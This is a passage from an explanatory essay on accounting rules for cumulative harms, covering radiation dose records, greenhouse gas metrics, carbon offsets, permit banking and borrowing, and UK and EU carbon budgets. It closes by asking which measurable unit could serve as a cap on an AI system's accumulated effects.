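effective dose = sum of (absorbed dose × radiation factor × organ factor)

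The ICRP uses a radiation factor of 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles, which do more damage for the same energy. The organ factors add up to 1 for the whole body, with 0.12 for the lungs and 0.04 for the thyroid. European law contains the same numbers, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013). For a worker with three exposures in a year, the conversion might look like this:

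| Exposure | Absorbed dose, mGy | Radiation factor | Organ factor | Effective dose, mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays, whole body | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Alpha-emitting dust, lungs | 1 | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Radioactive iodine, thyroid | 10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 4.8 |

The iodine deposits ten times as much energy per kilogram of tissue as the dust does, but adds only a sixth as much to the total.

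These factors are partly conventions. For alpha particles, the limited human data suggest a value of 10 to 20 for lung and liver cancer and a lower one for leukaemia, so a factor of 20 probably overstates some doses. In 2007 the ICRP cut the factor for protons from 5 to 2, which reduced the dose counted for the same exposure by 60%. The ICRP still has employers treat the factors as exact when they check doses against the limits, because otherwise every employer near a limit would have a reason to dispute the factors.

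The conversion ignores differences between people. The organ factors are averages over both sexes and all ages, and the figure in a worker's record is the dose that an imaginary "Reference Person" would have received in the same conditions. A woman of 25 and a man of 60 with the same exposures therefore get the same entry, although her risk of a later cancer is probably higher. In *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) defend the average as an equitable and workable basis for limits, but warn that it cannot replace a proper estimate of one person's risk. The trade-off seems reasonable, because limits tailored to each person's risk would close some jobs to young women and leave them open to older men.

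Greenhouse gas accounts express emissions of other gases as carbon dioxide equivalent, usually by multiplying the tonnes emitted by the gas's 100-year *global warming potential*. This is the heat a tonne of the gas traps over a century divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps. Countries reporting under the Paris Agreement use 28 for methane, so the source that Lynch and colleagues simulated, which emits 4 million tonnes of methane a year, counts as 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Over 20 years, the factor would be about 80, because most of methane's warming comes early.

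With either factor, the account treats a short-lived gas as if it accumulated. The methane from a steady source levels off, but the account still grows by 112 million tonnes every year. Lynch and colleagues demonstrate an alternative, known as GWP-star, which depends mostly on how emissions have changed over the past 20 years:

charge = 28 × (4 × methane this year − 3.75 × methane 20 years ago)

For the new source, this gives 448 million tonnes a year for the first 20 years and 28 million a year after that. The two methods reach the same total, 11.2 billion tonnes, after 100 years. The conventional account is too low before then and too high afterwards.

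GWP-star follows the temperature better, but critics object to how it treats newcomers. A country that has kept a large cattle herd for decades would be charged for 28 million tonnes a year, while a poorer country that had just built up an identical herd would be charged for 16 times as much. If the first country halved its herd, it would even earn a credit of 196 million tonnes a year for 20 years while still emitting methane. The formula describes fairly well what each change does to the temperature, but it is a poor guide to who should pay. Separate limits, with a cumulative cap for carbon dioxide and a rate limit for methane, would avoid the conversion, but a company could no longer offset its carbon dioxide emissions with a cheaper cut in methane.

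### Charging for harm that comes later

Some radioactive substances stay in the body for decades. Suppose a worker inhales dust that settles in the bones and delivers 0.4 mSv a year for the next 50 years. The employer could enter 0.4 mSv in the record each year, or 20 mSv at once.

The ICRP recommends counting the whole *committed dose* towards the limit in the year of the intake. The committed dose is the total that an intake will deliver over 50 years for adults, or up to the age of 70 for children. In this example it would use up a full year's average allowance, although the worker has so far received only a fiftieth of the dose.

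Charging the dose as it arrives would leave a large loophole. Under a limit of 20 mSv a year, a worker could inhale enough dust in one year to receive 20 mSv a year for 50 years, a total of 1,000 mSv. That is 50 times as much dust as the limit would allow if the whole dose were charged in the year of intake. The recorded dose would stay within the limit every year, though the worker would have no allowance left for other exposures.

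Charging up front also keeps later years within the limit. Let d₁ be the dose that one intake delivers in its first year, d₂ the dose in its second year, and so on. If the worker inhales the same amount every year, the dose actually received in year *n* comes from that year's intake and all the earlier ones:

dose in year n = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

For the first 50 years, this sum can't exceed d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀, which is the committed dose from a single intake. So if each year's committed dose is at most 20 mSv, the dose received in any of those years is also at most 20 mSv. The employer doesn't have to check old intakes to know that this year's dose is within the limit. This method is also fairer between employers, because the charge falls on the company that let the dust into the air and not on a later one.

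The rule has drawbacks. A worker who inhales the dust at 60 uses up allowance for doses that would arrive up to the age of 110. Harrison and colleagues note that the method is cautious for substances that stay in the body a long time but makes little difference for the many that deliver most of their dose within a year. The charge also depends on a forecast. Technicians estimate the intake from body scans or urine samples, and standard models then predict where the substance will go and how long it will stay. The employer may adjust the forecast for the size and chemical form of the particles, but not for a worker whose body clears them unusually fast.

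Carbon accounts follow the same principle in part. A tonne of carbon dioxide counts in full in the year of its release, although it will warm the planet for centuries. But a company that builds a gas-fired power station expected to emit a million tonnes a year for 40 years doesn't have to record 40 million tonnes when the station opens. The difference is reasonable because the owner can close a power station early, whereas doctors can do little about plutonium in a bone. Charging everything up front makes most sense when nobody can stop the later harm after the first step. It also requires a model good enough to predict that harm. Medicine has one for plutonium, but a designer charging an AI system for delayed effects might not.

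### When the monitor fails

American power stations measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys every hour. They need an *allowance* for each ton they emit, and can sell any they don't use. If a broken monitor counted as zero emissions, operators would profit from breakdowns. Federal rules therefore set a substitute figure for the operator to report, which gets higher as the monitor's record gets worse.

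*Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the steps. The table applies them to a two-day gap in the data from an imaginary plant whose chimney gas normally contains 400 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur dioxide. The percentiles and the recorded maximum come from the last 720 hours of valid data.

| Hours with valid data | Substitute value | Example, ppm | Overstatement |
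|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile | 500 | 25% |
| 90–95% | 95th percentile | 550 | 38% |
| 80–90% | highest recorded value | 700 | 75% |
| below 80% | highest value the plant could produce | 2,000 | 400% |

(In the top two rows, the operator uses the average of the hours just before and after the gap if that average is higher.) The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone tampered with the monitor. An operator who lets the monitor deteriorate loses allowances automatically, and repairing it is usually cheaper.

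The cautious substitute for missing data is sometimes a low value. Operators fill gaps in oxygen data with a low value, for example, because a low oxygen reading means that less fresh air has diluted the chimney gas, which raises the calculated amount of fuel burned. Operators can avoid the harshest substitute values by proving that their pollution controls worked properly during the gap, which puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence.

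The rules are more lenient for short gaps. If the monitor has worked at least 95% of the time, the operator fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings from the hours on either side. A plant could in principle burn dirty coal during such a gap and report the cleaner hours around it. The possible gain is limited because other rules forbid operators to disrupt monitoring to avoid being measured, and 5% of a year is only 438 hours. Punishing every brief fault would also be expensive for honest operators. The eCFR's *Procedures for estimating missing data* applies the same procedures to carbon dioxide from these plants.

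A similar rule covers radiation workers with incomplete records. The eCFR's *Determination of prior occupational dose* requires an employer to reduce a worker's allowance by 12.5 mSv for each quarter of the current year that it can't account for. That is one-fourth of the yearly limit, the most a worker could receive each quarter at an even pace without exceeding the limit. The average measurable dose at American reactors was 1.37 mSv for all of 2024, so the deduction is about 36 times a typical quarter's dose.

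Such a rule is hard to apply in a disaster. *Nuclear Janitors* (Hecht, 2013) reports that some 40% of the clean-up workers at Fukushima had no radiation monitor during the first two weeks, because the tsunami had washed away most of the 5,000 devices. Assuming the maximum dose for all of these workers would have sent home people the plant urgently needed.

### Credits for emissions that didn't happen

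A *carbon offset* is a negative charge. A company that emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide pays someone else to prevent or remove 100 tonnes, and then reports net emissions of zero. A chimney monitor can't check this claim, because the credit depends on a comparison with something that never happened:

credits = emissions expected without the project − actual emissions

The project has to be *additional*, meaning the reduction would not have happened without the money from credits. Suppose a forest owner says that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares without the project, and only 200 are cleared. At 400 tonnes a hectare, the owner can sell 320,000 credits. If loggers would really have cleared only 300 hectares, the project saved 40,000 tonnes, and seven out of eight credits represent no reduction.

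The buyer, seller and auditor of an offset have little reason to object to a high estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. A high estimate gives the seller more credits and the buyer a lower price, and the seller usually pays the auditor. Uncertainty about a power station's emissions raises the reported figure, whereas uncertainty about an offset gives the seller room to claim a larger reduction.

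Researchers can estimate the missing comparison by finding similar forests or households without a project. Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 such studies, which covered 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits issued so far. They also drew on 51 studies of similar measures that had not earned credits. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share varied widely by type:

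| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power; improved forest management | no significant reduction |

If only 16% of credited reductions are real, a company that offsets 100 tonnes still adds 84 tonnes to the atmosphere while its account shows zero. It would need to buy 625 credits to cancel the 100 tonnes. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) also found over-crediting in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*. The cookstove projects they sampled had received about nine times as many credits as they should have, partly because the projects overestimated how much people used the new stoves.

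These results cover only a fifth of credits, and many of the projects used older methods that certifiers have since tightened. But the industrial gas projects did best partly because a factory can measure the gas it destroys, so tighter methods may not help much where the comparison is guesswork. Regulators could borrow from the power station rules and issue credits only for the low end of the estimated range. That would make offsets more expensive and remove some of the cheapest ones.

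Even a real reduction may not last. A tree that stores carbon today may burn in 20 years, while the carbon dioxide it was supposed to cancel is still warming the planet. Many programmes therefore keep a *buffer pool*, a shared reserve into which each forest project puts some of its credits. When a forest burns, the programme cancels credits from the reserve to cover the loss. Like an insurance fund, the reserve can run out if too many forests burn at once.

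California's buffer pool is supposed to cover losses of forest carbon for 100 years. Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, estimated that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the pool in less than a decade, equal to at least 95% of the part meant to cover fire for the whole century. The rest of the pool is for other risks, such as disease and drought, and a warmer climate makes several of these risks more likely to occur together. A buffer sized from past fires is therefore likely to be too small. Forest carbon credits are better suited to offset a short-lived gas than to offset fossil carbon dioxide.

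### Whose account is it?

A dose limit protects a worker only if the doses from every employer go into the same record. American licence holders reported monitoring 133,240 people in 2024, but that total counted many people more than once. The actual number was 90,579, of whom 22,509 had worked under two or more licence holders, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026).

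| Reactor workers, 2024 | Counted by employer | Counted by person |
|---|---|---|
| Number monitored | 122,389 | 81,608 |
| Average measurable dose, mSv | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| Number with 10 mSv or more | 113 | 374 |
| Combined dose, person-rem | 4,903 | 4,903 |

The combined dose is the same in both columns, but more than two-thirds of the people with the highest doses cannot be identified from the separate records. The gap was wider in 1995, when 135 people had reached 30 mSv or more but only five of the employers' records showed a dose that high. Even with the records merged, no reactor worker has exceeded 50 mSv in a year since at least 1994.

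In the American system, a new employer must find out what dose the worker has already received that year, and may accept a signed statement from the worker or the previous employer. The employer can also request the worker's history from the NRC's central database, as REIRS's *What's New* page explains. When a commenter suggested a record that workers would carry with them, the NRC replied that it has authority over licence holders but not individual workers. It added that Japan and other countries had used a dose "passport" successfully.

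A worker's total can still omit small doses. An employer in the United States may not have to record an internal dose below 10% of the limit, so a worker could receive internal doses of 4 mSv at each of five plants and have none of the 20 mSv recorded. The NRC has acknowledged this difficulty, which arises because no employer can predict where a worker will go next. Plants typically test workers for contamination when they arrive and when they leave, which detects some of the unrecorded dose.

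These checks matter because the nuclear industry has long used temporary workers to spread the dose. In the 1970s American plants began hiring "jumpers", who crawled into steam generators for a few minutes of repair work. *Nuclear Janitors Risk Health and Safety* (Christy, 1984) cites a Clark University study which found that the number of temporary workers rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to 23,000 in 1976, and their share of the total dose from 24% to 47%. Some worked at five plants in one year, and plants relied entirely on them to report their earlier doses. In 1982 an industry group calculated that a shared computer record would cost about $150,000. Too few utilities agreed to take part, and 13 refused to contribute anything.

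Japan built an employment system around the practice, with up to eight layers of subcontractors. Workers at the bottom cleaned the most radioactive areas so that skilled workers could stay longer. France adopted a similar system in the late 1980s, and Hecht cites research finding that subcontracted workers received 80% of the dose in French plants.

Temporary workers who reach their dose limit usually lose their jobs, which gives them a reason to falsify the records meant to protect them. Some workers at Fukushima left their dosimeters in a corner before going to work, and one supervisor had his team make lead cases for theirs. A quarter of the clean-up workers in a 2012 survey had received no dose reports from their employers.

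This makes it hard to accept the NRC's praise for the Japanese passport at face value. Hecht (2012) writes in *Nuclear nomads* that temporary workers had no compulsory central system for tracking their total exposure and health. The two accounts may be compatible, because a passport is only as accurate as the readings employers enter in it. Guaranteeing pay to workers who reach the limit would probably improve those readings more than a better form would.

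Recording dose by plant as well as by person catches some of what individual records miss. Operators of American reactors report the combined dose of everyone who works there, and hiring more people doesn't reduce it. The NRC compares plants by their three-year average and considers the ranking when it plans inspections. The average fell from 60 person-rem per reactor in 2023 to 53 in 2024. This total is of little use if a plant can leave out its contractors, as Hecht says utilities did.

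Countries can shift emissions between accounts in much the same way. A national greenhouse gas account covers emissions within the country's borders. Suppose a country closes a steelworks that made a million tonnes of steel a year and emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, then imports the same amount from a plant that emits 2.5 tonnes. The emissions in its account fall by 2 million tonnes a year, while world emissions rise by half a million. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping are left out of every country's total, because countries report them separately.

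Charging the country that uses the steel would remove the incentive to move production abroad. But it would require reliable data from foreign factories, which the importing government can't inspect as it can its own, and it would give the exporting country less reason to clean up its plants. The European Union combines the two approaches. Its factories pay for their own emissions, and since January 2026 importers of steel, cement and a few other goods have owed a charge for the emissions from making them. An importer without verified figures from the factory has to use default values, which include a mark-up.

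## Banking and borrowing between periods

A polluter's emissions rarely match its allowance for a period exactly. A regulator can let the unused allowance lapse or carry forward, and can treat excess emissions as a violation or deduct them from the next period's allowance. Economists have found that whether moving an allowance between periods is harmless depends on how the pollutant does its damage.

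### The same tonnes on different dates

Suppose a factory may release 100 units in each of two periods. It could release 100 each time, bank 40 by releasing 60 and then 140, or borrow 40 by releasing 140 and then 60. The table compares the three paths for three kinds of harm.

| Path | Releases | Final stock, no decay | Highest stock, half decays between periods | Damage that grows with the square of the flow |
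|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100, 100 | 200 | 150 | 20,000 |
| Banking | 60, 140 | 200 | 170 | 23,200 |
| Borrowing | 140, 60 | 200 | 140 | 23,200 |

If the pollutant doesn't decay, all three paths end with the same stock, so one-for-one trading between periods is compatible with a cumulative cap. It can also save money. If cleaning up a unit costs 20 euros in the first period and 50 in the second, cleaning up 40 units early saves 1,200 euros. Timing still matters a little, because borrowing brings the stock to 140 a period sooner, and any damage the stock does along the way also starts sooner.

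If half the stock decays between periods, banking pushes the stock above a ceiling of 150 that the even path would have met. The 40 units that the factory held back would have shrunk to 20 by the second period, so saving them made room for only 20 more. If the factory instead got one unit later for every two it saved, it could release 60 and then 120, and the stock would peak at 150. In general, if a fraction δ of the stock decays each period, a unit banked for *n* periods should shrink to (1 − δ)ⁿ units, so that the savings decay as fast as the pollutant.

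When damage depends on the flow, both uneven paths do 16% more harm than the even one. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to move emissions between periods will in many cases pollute too much early and too little later, because money earns interest.

Suppose the two periods are ten years apart, the interest rate is 5% a year, and cleaning up the last unit costs 50 euros in either period. By borrowing one unit, the factory avoids spending 50 euros now and spends it in ten years instead. It can cover that by setting aside 31 euros today, so it gains 19 euros. If each further unit costs a euro more to clean up than the one before, the factory will keep borrowing until it releases about 112 units in the first period and 88 in the second. If the fish downstream die when a period's release exceeds 110 units, they die in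 the first period, even though the factory keeps to its total of 200.

Kling and Rubin's remedy, which they call modified banking, charges and pays interest in permits. At 5% compound interest a year, a factory that borrows one unit must return 1.63 units ten years later. The later clean-up then costs 50 euros in today's money, so the factory gains nothing by waiting. According to Hasegawa and Salant's (2015) review, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, Kling and Rubin warn that the remedy works only if the harm from each extra unit rises in a straight line and doesn't change over time. The regulator must also have issued the right number of permits initially.

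Adding the same interest to banked units would undermine a cap on a pollutant that doesn't decay. A factory that banked 100 units could release 163 of them ten years later, leaving the stock 63 units higher than the cap was meant to allow. The correction for a decaying stock shrinks banked units instead of adding interest, so a regulator who picks the wrong correction can do worse than one who trades one for one.

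Some pollutants do harm both on release and as they build up. For these, Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, worked out an exchange ratio for moving permits between periods. The ratio reflects all the future damage from a unit of emissions, discounted at the interest rate plus the pollutant's decay rate. To set it, the regulator has to know how much damage an extra unit does, how that damage changes over time, and what it costs firms to clean up. Leiby and Rubin acknowledge that a regulator who knew all this could simply issue the right number of permits for each period and forbid transfers between periods.

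In 2001, Yates and Cronshaw offered a rougher guide for regulators who don't know firms' costs. As Hasegawa and Salant describe their model, transfers between periods are worth allowing if the damage from each extra unit of pollution rises more slowly as emissions increase than the cost of cleaning up each extra unit rises as cleanup increases. Carbon dioxide probably meets this condition because one year's emissions add little to the existing stock, but sewage in a small river probably doesn't.

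### What the rules allow

Most real programmes don't use these refinements. They set a one-for-one trading ratio, allow nearly unlimited banking and restrict borrowing. The table combines the British rule with some of the programmes that Hasegawa and Salant list.

| Programme | Banking | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| UK carbon budgets | any surplus, if the minister decides to | up to 1% of the next budget |
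| US sulphur dioxide market | unlimited | none |
| Eastern US market for nitrogen oxides | unlimited, but large banks lose value | none |
| EU carbon market | not from the first phase to the second; unlimited since 2008 | in effect, from the next year's allowances |
| California carbon market | unlimited | within a three-year period |
| Waxman–Markey climate bill (US, never enacted) | unlimited | free from the next year; with interest from two to five years ahead |

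The nitrogen oxides market followed the theory most closely. These gases form smog on hot summer days, so using many banked permits in one summer could do serious harm. When the bank exceeded a tenth of the yearly budget, plants had to give up two banked permits per ton for part of what they withdrew.

Bans on borrowing also leave room for short-term borrowing. Firms settle their accounts once a year or once every three years, and Hasegawa and Salant point out that between those dates they can emit more than they hold permits for. California limits this debt by requiring permits for 30% of emissions each year. A plant that emits 100 tonnes a year therefore owes permits for 240 tonnes at the end of three years instead of 300.

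Section 17 of Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* covers transfers between five-year carbon budgets. The minister may add all or part of a surplus to the next budget, or take up to 1% of the next budget to cover an overspend. Before doing either, the minister must consult the devolved governments and obtain advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent statutory body. The minister must decide by 31 May in the second year after the earlier budget ends, by which time the final emissions figures are available.

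For the 2018–2022 budget, the minister could have borrowed at most 19.5 million tonnes (Mt), while the surplus available for banking was 20 times as large. The borrowing limit equalled about two and a half weeks of emissions at the 2022 rate, which is probably enough to cover a cold winter or a late revision of the figures.

### Why lenders of pollution are cautious

A company that banks a tonne hasn't emitted it yet. If the company goes bankrupt and nobody takes over its permits, total emissions end up below the cap. A borrowed tonne has already been emitted in exchange for a promise to cut later, and if the borrower closes down before the cut is due, the regulator can't enforce that promise.

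Regulators could charge for this risk as banks do. If one borrowed tonne in ten is never repaid, asking for 1.11 tonnes back per tonne borrowed would cover the losses on average. But a higher charge also makes default more tempting, and defaults may come all at once. When permits become very expensive, every borrower faces a costly repayment in the same year, and together they have a strong case for relief.

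The Los Angeles market for smog-forming gases shows how quickly a regulator can grant relief when firms run short of permits. The market allowed almost no banking, so firms had few saved permits when California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 forced old power stations to run hard. Permit prices rose about tenfold, a shock that a bank of saved permits would have softened, and the regulator took the power stations out of the market. These firms hadn't formally borrowed permits, but an industry that had borrowed heavily could have made the same argument for relief.

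Governments can default too. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, gave industrial countries emission limits for 2008–2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for each tonne of excess. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its emissions were still far above that in December 2011, when it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it never made up any of the excess. The 30% penalty could not be enforced against a country that was free to leave, and it may have made leaving more attractive.

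In Britain, a minister who borrowed from the next five-year carbon budget would usually leave the repayment to a successor. A government that remains in office can also postpone the deadline, as the Chesapeake Bay states did after missing their 2025 nitrogen goal.

There is still a case for letting firms borrow small amounts. A factory that has ordered cleaner equipment may need two years to install it, and a strict ban on borrowing could force it to close in the meantime. Regulators can permit such loans but set low limits and require down payments, so that no one builds up a debt too large to enforce.

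### Early cuts under the sulphur dioxide programme

Theory predicts that banking will lead firms to cut emissions earlier if they expect limits to tighten. Feenstra and Padrón-Fumero found in a model that firms allowed to trade emissions over time invest earlier and meet future standards ahead of schedule. The American sulphur dioxide market provided a test of this, because its limits tightened on a date that everyone knew in advance. From 1995 the dirtiest coal plants received fairly generous allocations. In 2000 the government reduced those allocations and extended the market to most other power plants.

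In 1995 the participating plants emitted about 5.3 million tons, although they had allowances for 8.7 million. By the end of 1999 they had banked more than 11 million allowances, which they then began to use, as economists had expected. In 2000 emissions were about 11.2 million tons, 12% more than the roughly 10 million new allowances for that year but still well below the 15.7 million tons that power plants emitted in 1990.

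Early cuts were especially useful here because fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide soon make people ill, and acid rain gradually strips nutrients from forest soils. The country therefore gained from cleaner air in the 1990s, even though power plants later used the allowances they had saved.

Banking was responsible for only part of the cuts in emissions. Cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for power stations much further east, and some stations would have switched to it without any programme. They earned allowances for those cuts as well.

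Companies that had cut emissions early and banked their allowances eventually lost most of the value of those they still held. Stricter federal rules introduced after 2010 didn't accept the old allowances, and the price fell from more than $1,500 a ton in late 2005 to less than a dollar in 2012. Anyone who remembers that loss will be slower to bank allowances under the next programme.

### Britain's spare 391 million tonnes

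The opposite worry about banking is that a surplus nobody worked for will allow a burst of emissions later. Britain had to deal with such a surplus in 2024. Its third carbon budget had allowed 2,544 Mt of greenhouse gases, in carbon dioxide equivalent, for 2018–2022. The UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024) put the country's account at 2,153 Mt, which left 391 Mt, or 15%, unused.

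Most of this surplus had little to do with British climate policy, and a British think-tank analyst quoted by Smeeton in *Carbon budget surplus* called it "a fluke". Gabbatiss (2024) reports the Climate Change Committee's estimate that about half came from a tighter EU emissions cap than expected. Until 2020, the UK's carbon accounts counted emissions from power stations and factories in the EU carbon market as equal to the country's share of the EU cap, whatever they actually emitted. When that share turned out smaller than planned, the counted emissions fell automatically. Most of the rest of the surplus came from a weak economy and reduced travel during the pandemic.

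The committee advised the government in February 2024 not to carry over any of the surplus. The 2023–2027 budget was 1,950 Mt, and the extra 391 Mt would have raised it by a fifth, to 2,341 Mt. Britain could then have legally emitted an average of 468 Mt a year, about 15% more than in 2022. To get back on course in the following budget, it would have had to cut emissions twice as fast as the government planned.

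Carrying the surplus over would have let Britain emit up to 391 Mt more over the ten years, an amount that the pandemic and an accounting rule had kept off the account. Without the transfer, the most it could emit was 2,153 + 1,950 = 4,103 Mt. A minister could have replied that the two budgets add up to 4,494 Mt either way, an argument that BusinessGreen's *Blowing the budget* anticipated. But Britain could have emitted that full amount only with the transfer.

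Banking therefore leaves actual total emissions unchanged only if firms or governments cut emissions in order to bank the savings. Without the option to bank, they would have emitted those tonnes in the first period, so emitting them in the second does not raise the total. A surplus produced by luck would have existed anyway, so every tonne of it used later adds to the total.

The committee also objected that it had recommended the size of each budget on the basis that nothing would carry forward, as its interim chair, Piers Forster, wrote in *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over*. Forster also leads the yearly update from which the global carbon budgets above come. Parliament had set the 2023–2027 budget when the goal for 2050 was an 80% cut, so the budget was already looser than required by the net zero goal adopted in 2019.

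The government agreed, and announced on 21 May 2024, ten days before the deadline, that it would not use the surplus. Tomlinson (2024), the energy minister, recalled that the government of 2008 had said carry-forward was essential as an incentive for early action. He said the government was forgoing it because Britain was on track to beat the next budget without help.

Britain's emissions were 384 Mt below its second budget, for 2013–2017, and in 2019 an earlier government did carry 88 Mt of that surplus forward, against the committee's advice. Utility Week reported that ministers wanted a reserve in case statisticians revised the baseline for measuring emissions. That is a more defensible reason to bank a surplus, since a change in measurement can push a country over its budget even if its actual emissions are the same. The government later told the committee that it would not use the 88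 Mt, and the final account for 2018–2022 leaves the budget at its original size.

Britain's first three budgets ended with surpluses of 36, 384 and 391 Mt. None has yet loosened a later budget, but the law would have allowed all three to do so. If ministers had carried every surplus forward in full, the 2023–2027 budget would have grown from 1,950 to 2,761 Mt. That is 552 Mt a year, 36% more than Britain emitted in 2022. Because the budgets shrink over time, the same surplus is a larger share of a later budget. The 391 Mt surplus was 15% of its own budget but would be 73% of the 535 Mt budget for 2038–2042.

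Carry-forward is also a weaker incentive for a government than for a company. A power station that saves allowances can use or sell them, but a minister who funds early cuts creates room that a successor, perhaps from another party, may use to slow down. Removing the power to carry forward, or limiting it to a few per cent to cover revised figures, would probably reduce early action in Britain only slightly.

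The power to carry a surplus forward was still in the Act in August 2026. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), published that June, found Britain well on track to meet the 2023–2027 budget, with credible policies in place for the next one. It added that the country must beat both budgets because they predate the net-zero goal. A surplus is therefore both likely and necessary. A 10% surplus would be 195 Mt, enough to loosen the 2028–2032 budget by 11% if carried forward. The minister of the day will have until 31 May 2029 to decide whether to do so. Coutinho (2024), then the energy secretary, told Parliament that a future minister would have to make that decision.

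### Kyoto's paper tonnes

The Kyoto Protocol created a much larger surplus. It set limits for 2008–2012 relative to emissions in 1990, just before the economies of Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe collapsed. Factories closed, and emissions fell far below the limits that negotiators later agreed. Critics called the unused allowances "hot air". By the end of 2012, countries held enough of them to cover more than 10 billion tonnes, well over a year of US greenhouse gas emissions.

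The treaty let countries carry these allowances forward without limit. If other countries had bought and used them all, they could have met their next targets with little actual reduction in emissions. In Doha in 2012, governments restricted how many old allowances a country could buy, and several likely buyers, including the European Union and Japan, promised to buy none. Russia took no target for the second period, so it had no further use for its old allowances.

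The feared burst didn't happen, largely because buyers refused to take part. But the claims remained after the targets ended, and until 2020 the Australian government planned to count its Kyoto surplus towards its 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement, which would have reduced the cuts it had to make.

### A reserve that shrinks the bank

The European Union's emissions trading system requires power stations, factories and airlines to hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, regulators issued too many allowances, and firms couldn't carry the surplus into the next phase. The price fell almost to zero in 2007 because an allowance that was about to expire was worth nothing to a firm that already had enough.

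Since 2008 firms have been able to bank allowances without limit, which kept the price above zero. But the recession of 2008 and 2009 cut industrial output while the supply of allowances stayed the same, and firms also used more than a billion cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 there were about 2.1 billion spare allowances, more than a year's emissions from the plants covered, and the price had fallen from nearly 30 euros in mid-2008 to less than 5. When it was around 6 euros, Hasegawa and Salant noted that many people considered it dangerously low.

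Emissions kept falling, so here too the surplus didn't cause a visible burst, but it did slower damage. At 5 euros a tonne, a company had little reason to replace a coal boiler that might run for another 30 years, and it knew that the spare allowances could cover the boiler's emissions for a long time.

The EU responded with the *market stability reserve*, which began operating in 2019. Each year officials count the allowances in circulation. If there are more than 833 million, they move part of the allowances due for auction over the following 12 months into the reserve. If there are fewer than 400 million, they release 100 million from it. The rule leaves some surplus in the market because power companies sell electricity years ahead and buy allowances in advance to match.

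At first the reserve could only delay the use of allowances, because those it held might return to the market later. A 2018 reform allowed it to cancel them, which reduces the total emissions permitted. In January 2023 about 2.5 billion allowances became invalid, nearly two years' worth of emissions at the time.

Another reform in 2023 kept the amount held back at 24% of the surplus until 2030 and provided for cancelling any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million. The reform also fixed a flaw at the threshold. The old rule would have held back 200 million allowances if 834 million were in circulation but none if 832 million were, so a tiny change in the count could move the price. When the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, the new rule holds back only the part above 833 million.

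The reserve gradually shrinks a large bank of allowances. If firms emitted exactly as much as each year's cap allowed, a surplus of 2,000 million allowances would fall to 1,520 million after one year, 1,155 million after two and 878 million after three, and would reach 833 million in the fourth. A token bucket also limits savings, but it immediately discards everything above its maximum.

The rule applies equally to a surplus that firms built up by cutting emissions early and to one caused by a recession. It treats early savers better than the American sulphur dioxide programme did, because it withholds new allowances from auction and lets firms keep all the ones they have saved. The shortage at auction also tends to make those saved allowances more valuable. Governments have fewer allowances to sell, though higher prices may make up for some of the lost revenue.

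## What a cap on AI could count

Firms can bank and trade emission allowances because everyone agrees what an allowance stands for. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, and a monitor in the chimney can measure it. A cap on the accumulated effects of an AI system needs a unit that is about as consistent and measurable.

### Three conditions

Such a quantity has to meet three conditions:

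1. The operator can measure the charge for an action, or put an upper limit on it, before the action happens. Otherwise the ledger can record an overspend but can't prevent one.
2. Charges add up. If one action costs 3 units and another costs 4, doing both uses up 7 units of the cap.
3. The total tracks the harm. When the total rises, so does the damage that the cap is there to limit.

For the payment agent described earlier, money meets all three criteria. Each amount is known before the agent pays, amounts can be added together, and a million euros sent to the wrong accounts is a loss of up to a million euros. But a cap on payments doesn't limit other harms, such as leaked medical records. The table compares money with four broader candidates.

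| Candidate | Known before the act? | Do charges add up? | Does the total track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid out | yes | yes | financial loss only |
| Privacy loss | yes, for results with added noise | yes, as an upper bound | loosely |
| Computation | yes, approximately | yes | weakly |
| Autonomous actions | yes | yes | weakly |
| Expected harm | only as an estimate | yes, unless harms interact | yes, if the estimates are right |

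### Privacy loss

The best existing example of a cap on something abstract comes from statistics. *Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Take two databases that are identical except for one person's data. A method of publishing results is differentially private if no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other:

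P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

The number ε is the privacy loss, and e is about 2.718. (The same letter stood for a model's chance of error earlier, but the two are unrelated.) If ε is 0, the result reveals nothing about you. Many systems use a slightly looser definition that allows a tiny probability of exceeding the bound.

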